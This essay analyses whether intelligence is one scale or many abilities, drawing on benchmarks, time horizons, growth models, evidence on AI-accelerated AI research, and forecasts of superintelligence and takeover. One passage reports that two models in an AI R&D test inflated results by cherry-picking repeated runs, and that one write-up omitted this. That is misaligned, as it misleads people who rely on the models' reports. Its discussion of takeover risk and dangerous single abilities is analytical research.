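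OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher score. The harness does account for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but preserving a player's reasoning does not teach it the rules of a game. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move and had only a notepad would also play badly, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with people's.

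Smaller systems have improved quickly too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of a contest on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The average human test-taker gets about 60%. The winner of the same contest's ARC-AGI-3 section scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on that section's public leaderboard using an open model and one graphics processor. The system learned each game without changing its network, by trying a few actions at a time and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

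The Policy Lab expected models to reach expert level on its puzzle axis in spring 2027. That date now looks too late, although the axis depends mainly on older puzzles.

However, counting actions leaves out the cost of running the model. Running Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the better harness cost about $19,000, so people might still be more efficient if efficiency were measured in money. The count also leaves out everything a model practised before it saw the game, which Chollet's formula includes in the denominator.

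Other kinds of learning seem harder for AI. In a test called EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from this experience. Astra came out two months later, so the result may already be out of date. The result does fit the scores of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 for storing long-term memories.

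It suggests that learning ability is not a single quantity either. A model can work out the rules of a short game very efficiently and still fail to carry lessons from one long game to the next. Its developers can teach it something permanently, but this usually takes far more practice than a person would need. People are slower than Astra at some of the short games, but they still remember what they learned a week later.

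*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of AGI, points out that the ten-ability test from Hendrycks and colleagues measures coverage of different fields and does not require transfer to new conditions. A model could therefore get full marks on the test and still be an inefficient learner by Chollet's standard, while a very efficient learner that had not yet studied much could score poorly.

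### What would "twice as intelligent" mean?

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank people and models, we could not say how much more intelligent one was than another, because a ranking is only an ordinal scale. Similarly, we cannot tell from the finishing places in a race whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. "Twice" only makes sense on a ratio scale, such as weight or temperature in kelvins, which has a true zero.

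The 2026 essay about the bat scientist argues that charts of AI progress have no good y-axis. These charts usually present capability as though it had at least an interval scale, when the data support little more than a ranking. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to say 50% better.

The percentage difference between two models' scores on Epoch AI's index depends on the zero point, which Epoch chose for convenience. Epoch gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48, so Claude Fable 5 appears 8% more capable. If we subtract 137.52 from every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts exactly the same benchmark results. But GPT-5 then scores 12.48 and Claude Fable 5 scores 24.96, so Claude Fable 5 appears twice as capable.

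The size of a step is not fixed either. In the simplest version of Epoch's formula, in which every benchmark has a slope of 1, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C-D)}} = \frac{e^C}{e^C + e^D} = \frac{X}{X + Y}$$

where $X = e^C$ and $Y = e^D$. We can therefore call either C or X the model's capability. If C rises by one unit a year, X grows about 2.7-fold a year. One chart shows steady progress and the other an explosion, yet they predict the same score on every test. No benchmark result could tell us which chart is right.

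X does have one attractive property. Doubling it doubles the odds of a correct answer, so a model that was right half the time would then be right two times out of three. But in practice, benchmarks have different slopes. With the slopes from Epoch's own example, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 multiplies the odds by about 14 on ARC-AGI and by only 2.7 on WeirdML. Even if the slopes were equal, doubling a model's odds of answering a benchmark's questions correctly would not make it twice as intelligent.

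IQ has the same weakness. Test publishers rank people's scores and then spread them along a bell curve with an average of 100, so the distance between an IQ of 100 and one of 115 is a matter of convention. An IQ of 150 doesn't mean that someone is 50% more intelligent than average, because the average of 100 is also a convention. If publishers had set it at zero, the percentage couldn't be calculated.

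Some measures have a true zero. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Counting doublings is more sensible than treating capability as proportional to minutes, which would make the step between these two versions a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Going from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, whereas going from one minute to 293 is about eight.

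The minutes are a ratio scale for the length of tasks, but not for intelligence. The number of digits a person can recall isn't a ratio scale for intelligence either. The students who went from seven digits to more than 80 could remember over eleven times as many, but nobody would say they had become eleven times as intelligent.

The lack of units makes it harder to tell whether AI progress is speeding up. Both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon seem to rise faster from 2024. But many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and they strongly emphasized mathematics and reasoning, which newer models were especially good at. The essay calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, which could make steady improvement look like acceleration, but it acknowledges that this evidence is inconclusive.

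Better units for intelligence might still be found. Early thermometers also disagreed, because mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different ways, and physicists needed a theory of heat before they had a scale that did not depend on the liquid. Nobody has a theory like that for intelligence, so for now Bostrom's growth equation has no unit for its main quantity. More specific questions are easier to measure because they can be about dollars, error rates or working hours, which already have units.

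### Better at everything that matters

Häggström's rule for ranking minds needs neither weights nor units. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table and higher on seven, so by this rule it is the more intelligent of the two on these tests. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4 on ability i, then

$$\sum_i w_i f_i(a_i) > \sum_i w_i f_i(b_i)$$

for any positive weights $w_i$ and any functions $f_i$ that always rise. The weights can be as arbitrary as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, and the functions can stretch or squeeze each scale as much as we like. GPT-5 stays ahead, although we still cannot say by how much.

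*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post on the newsletter AGI Friday, defends the idea of machines passing the human level in a similar way. It cites a parody in which sceptics say that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because "largeness" might mean height, weight, volume or something else. A cargo ship is clearly larger than a person despite this ambiguity. The post proposes that AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can find anything that people do better, even if the exact date is unclear.

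That standard may be too strict to be useful. Even according to the post, an adult human is not smarter than a chimpanzee in every way, and the exceptions no longer matter. So the comparison has to cover every ability that matters, and someone has to decide which those are. On the Policy Lab's August estimates, leaving out the untested Legacy QA axis, the best models probably beat the average person on every axis, but they beat experts only on science. The models' remaining weakness on puzzles does not matter for purposes that don't depend on solving puzzles.

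The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped to develop the post's argument, disagrees with part of it. He expects even very capable AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and are bad for them. But a system can often change its circumstances so that a weakness rarely comes up, much as people turn on a light because they see badly in the dark. He thinks AI could still threaten humanity's survival, but in a weirder way than a machine that smoothly solves every problem.

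## Which risk arguments survive if intelligence is many abilities?

Bostrom's growth equation has a single quantity that speeds up its own growth. If intelligence is many abilities, each ability needs its own equation, which must include how progress in the others affects it. Two abilities are enough to show the main possibilities.

### A model with two abilities

Let A be a system's ability at AI research, measured by how much research it gets done in a year compared with a company's human staff. Let P be its ability at persuasion, measured by how many people out of 100 change their minds after talking to it. The system starts at A = 1 and P = 10, and the best human persuader scores 30. These numbers are invented, but unlike scores on a capabilities index, both have a true zero. The gains over a year are

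$$\Delta A = sA, \qquad \Delta P = c\,\Delta A + \min\{3(1-s)A,\; F\}$$

Here s is the share of research effort that goes into AI research itself, and the rest goes into improving persuasion. The constant c is how much a gain in research also improves persuasion. F is the most that direct work can improve persuasion in a year, given how quickly real people provide feedback.

Suppose research gains do spill over, with c = 2, and the company works only on AI research. Research ability doubles every year, and persuasion rises from 10 to 40 in four years even though nobody works on it.

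Suppose that nothing spills over (c = 0) and feedback is unlimited. The company spends three years on AI research, and persuasion stays at 10. In the fourth year it puts its whole effort, now eight times as large, into persuasion, and the score rises by 24 points to 34. If the company had worked on persuasion from the start, it would have gained three points a year and taken seven years to pass the best human.

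In the final case, nothing spills over and feedback is slow, because the company has to wait months to see whether people stay persuaded. With F = 4, one-sixth of the effort in the fourth year uses up all the feedback, and the rest can go back to AI research. Persuasion then does not pass 30 until year nine.

| End of year | Spillover: A | Spillover: P | Directed effort: A | Directed effort: P | Slow feedback: A | Slow feedback: P |
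|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 8 | 34 | 14.7 | 14 |

The directed-effort case produces breadth without transfer. Being good at AI research doesn't make the system persuasive, but it provides a lot of labour for building one that is. Directed effort also gives less warning than spillover. A persuasion test at the end of year three would give the same score as at the start, and a year later the system would outscore everyone.

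Slow feedback delays this result but doesn't prevent it. Research could shorten the delay by helping the system learn more from each conversation. If it learned twice as much, F would be 8 and the system would pass the best human in year six. The company could also start collecting feedback sooner, which would bring the date forward by the same amount.

The model is generous to fast growth because, like the simplest case of Bostrom's equation, it leaves out diminishing returns.

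### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that A is growing in this way comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

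The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. "Twice as fast" assumes, by convention, that a point on the index means the same at every level. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the acceleration to AI.

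If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps to its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work, L, and computing power for experiments, C. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally,

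$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

Tripling the rate with the same C therefore takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because the easy discoveries have been used up faster than usual, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks these figures are far too high. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out C, the computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more of it. In the formula above, if C also tripled, L would only have to triple. Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers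 a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount rather than go back from the latest models to GPT-5.2. That corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster.

Tadepalli gives good reasons to distrust the tenfold figure, but he agrees that AI is making research faster and thinks the true speed-up is higher than the OpenAI survey implies. The survey is also weak evidence about Anthropic, whose internal models and ways of working may differ from OpenAI's.

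AI that speeds up a research team is still far from being able to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new training technique, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it. After adjusting for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and it seemed to have copied older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all.

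Both models inflated their reported results by repeating almost identical training runs so that one would come out well by luck. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. Newer models whose training data probably included the published technique still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the technique.

This is one task, judged against one human paper, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts agents' progress on easily verified tasks with their weaker results in two case studies of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

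These failures are compatible with METR's finding because AI research requires many abilities. Epoch AI has divided it into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. AI can greatly speed up a project while people still do the parts it is bad at. If AI did 90% of the work ten times as fast and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, the whole project would go about five times as fast. Good's 1959 argument doesn't require the machine to work alone, so partial automation can start the feedback he described. How far that feedback goes depends on whether AI also learns the remaining tasks, such as choosing a good question and judging honestly whether an experiment worked.

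### From research to other abilities

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's evidence is about AI's effect on AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman research to superhuman ability at everything else. The index METR used combines several fields, but a rise in it, as with other benchmark scores, could come from spillover between fields or from separate training in each.

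Research could spill over even if skills do not transfer, because a discovery may improve training itself. A better pretraining method would improve a model at law, chemistry and programming, while a practice environment for accountants would mainly improve accounting. Spillover therefore depends on what researchers discover as well as on how models learn. Developers seem to be relying increasingly on specialised training, which brings AI development closer to the directed-effort case.

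*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) predicts this sequence. It argues that companies serious about winning the race are trying to automate one job, AI research, and have little reason yet to automate anything else, except to raise or earn money. Other fields would then improve slowly until the companies turned to them.

Time horizons give some idea of how unevenly AI abilities have developed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared them across fields. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

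Models have improved a lot since then, but the comparison shows how two abilities can improve at the same rate and still pass the human level at different times. If both horizons double every four months and one is 64 times shorter, it is six doublings, or two years, behind.

Time horizons can also make progress look more general than it is. As Understanding AI notes, METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, and much human work is neither. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

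Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 online discussion that we should expect this kind of spread. Improving AI is one human activity among many, so there is no obvious reason for AI to become superhuman at it long before everything else. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he admitted making up the range. On this view, AI would already be changing many other fields by the time it dominated AI research, so an intelligence explosion would not begin in an otherwise normal world.

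Christiano's guess about the order is less certain because companies focus on programming and AI research. But his general point has held up well, because models became very strong at programming and mathematics while still making silly mistakes with pictures.

Another participant in the same discussion replied that the terrain may have thresholds. People did not evolve separate brain modules for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, yet these fields all developed within a few centuries of one another. An AI that could do one science well would therefore probably have what it needs for the rest. This is a reasonable argument for learning ability, but people still have to study each science separately, so it supports the directed-effort case more than spillover. If a company can train a model on many sciences in parallel, the difference between directed effort and spillover may be only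 a few months.

### The feedback bottleneck

Training in parallel works only if the model has something to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most abilities it won't have this, and that companies could fully automate AI research without quickly getting superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In Reed's view, an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without getting much better at the real tasks.

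Reed claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Models are good at programming partly because the internet contains a vast number of actual programs, whereas for most other work it contains descriptions and advice. A model can write convincingly about the board game Dominion and still play it badly, because it has learned to produce advice that looks good. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and thinks we are in that position for most tasks.

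One reply is that AI researchers, human or automated, will find methods that learn far more from the same data. Reed answers that most past gains of this kind seem to have come from better data, and that no method can learn from data that don't exist. For example, he doubts that any AI company has much evidence on which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army.

Another reply is that the system could practise in simulations. AlphaZero did this, but the rules of chess are known and it is always clear who won. An automated researcher trying to build a better politician would need a test of political skill, and Reed doubts it would know whether the test was any good. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software bugs. Markets are even harder to simulate, because nobody knows what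 customers want until they choose. Reed has a similar problem with other players in Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He plans his strategy for weeks, but after about five minutes his plans no longer fit what the others are doing.

Continual learning is the strongest reply to Reed's argument. A system needn't know everything before it leaves the data centre if it can learn very quickly afterwards. Reed says its designers would need a varied set of real problems to identify the best learning method. But four months after his essay appeared, GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person. Developers can evidently build some learning ability that works on new problems. However, the games respond immediately to every move, so they are not evidence that a system could learn quickly when each lesson takes months.

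Slow feedback is therefore a real bottleneck for some abilities and a weak one for others. Trials of a treatment for Alzheimer's disease take years. A hacking system can practise on copies of real software, where it is clear at once whether an attack worked. Whether a chatbot has persuaded someone is often clear within minutes, though persuasion that lasts for months would take longer to measure, and companies already run chatbots that talk to enormous numbers of people. Slow feedback gives less protection than it seems to, because several of the most dangerous abilities have quick feedback while some of the most useful ones do not.

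Reed does not think the bottleneck makes superintelligence impossible. He expects it to come through what he calls the laborious deployment of AI throughout the economy, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. He gives Alzheimer's as an example of a problem that a data centre full of geniuses would not solve alone.

### Dangers from a single ability

Some dangers don't depend on breadth of ability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run.

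Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day. If banks or governments had already adopted it, an attacker with the same model could have done serious harm, no matter how bad the model was at strategy or reading pictures.

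This case shows that one expert-level ability can be enough to make AI dangerous, especially when a person supplies the goal and does the rest of the work, so it is better evidence for misuse than for a takeover. People can withdraw a broken standard, and a system trying to take over would have to deal with such responses in many fields. The case does not show that a system built only for cryptography could have done what Claude Mythos Preview did, since that model has broad abilities.

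A system can also be very useful for research without being dangerous yet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Which arguments hold up?

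Replacing one quantity with many abilities affects some of the arguments much more than others.

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959: machines will help to design better machines | Stands | It needs only research ability, and AI is already speeding up research. The size of the eventual explosion is uncertain. |
| Good, 1965: a machine will beat people at every intellectual activity and leave them far behind | Weakens | Directed effort can produce the breadth, but fields with slow feedback will take longer. |
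| Bostrom's equation | Fails for intelligence as a whole | It works for research ability alone. Other abilities need equations of their own. |
| Yudkowsky's scale from mouse to Einstein | Fails as a single line | AI may still cross the human range quickly in any one ability. |
| A few strategic skills are enough to gain power | Stands | It never needed a single quantity, and hacking and some forms of persuasion have quick feedback. |
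| "Good at AI research, so soon good at everything" | Weakens | It needs spillover, or somebody to direct the research at each of the other abilities. |
| One expert-level ability can do great harm | Stands | It needs no breadth, as the attack on HAWK illustrates. |

"Weakens" here mostly means that the argument needs another premise. A defender of Good's 1965 version has to say who will train the machine in each field and where the feedback will come from. The premise is often plausible because companies have strong commercial reasons to do the training, but it can hold for programming without holding for running a country.

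The lack of a single scale of intelligence does not make an AI takeover unlikely either, because a takeover might need only a few strategic skills. Without a general factor, the main change would be in how we find out that an AI with those skills is coming, because progress in one skill would be weaker evidence of progress in the others.

### Forecasting one ability at a time

Extrapolating one number works best when the number measures the thing you want to predict. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will be able to replace all of a leading company's programmers. Its simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that the speed-up is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full replacement corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19,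 which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the forecast date is May 2028.

The forecast could easily be wrong, since the doubling time comes partly from surveys of enthusiastic employees. But it predicts future progress in programming from past progress in programming. The three forecasters also made predictions using time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates.

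A general index is a reasonable guide to abilities similar to those it measures, such as mathematics and programming, provided developers keep working on those skills. But measurement is becoming a problem even for these abilities. According to the title of METR's latest capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

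The index is a much weaker guide for persuasion, strategy or drug development. A useful forecast for one of these fields would need to include AI's current ability in it, whether developers are training for it, and how long each round of feedback takes. The directed-effort case shows why the current trend isn't enough. Persuasive ability stayed flat for three years, so a forecaster extrapolating that trend would have predicted no change, and would have done better to ask what the company could do if it assigned its researchers to persuasion.

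The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast uses research speed in this way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest source of the change in their forecast was METR's report, from which they estimate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

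They estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive in four ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report gives the middle of 2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Running their full model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. If Tadepalli is right about computing power for experiments, the February 2027 date is too early, because AI is responsible for less of the acceleration.

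All these methods track AI research, so extending them to expertise in every field takes a further assumption. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. It also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, the assumption Reed disputes. Eli Lifland had lengthened his forecast partly for this reason, and Kokotajlo named data efficiency and continual learning as the two limitations of current AI that seemed most plausible to him.

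Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving before 2028, and gives AI that beats experts at virtually everything a 50% chance by the same date. The second system would also be a superhuman researcher, so these estimates imply a 71% chance that it arrives before 2028 if a superhuman researcher does. METR's report could justify raising the 70%, but it contains almost no evidence about the 71%, which depends on how quickly AI can get practice at tasks other than AI research.
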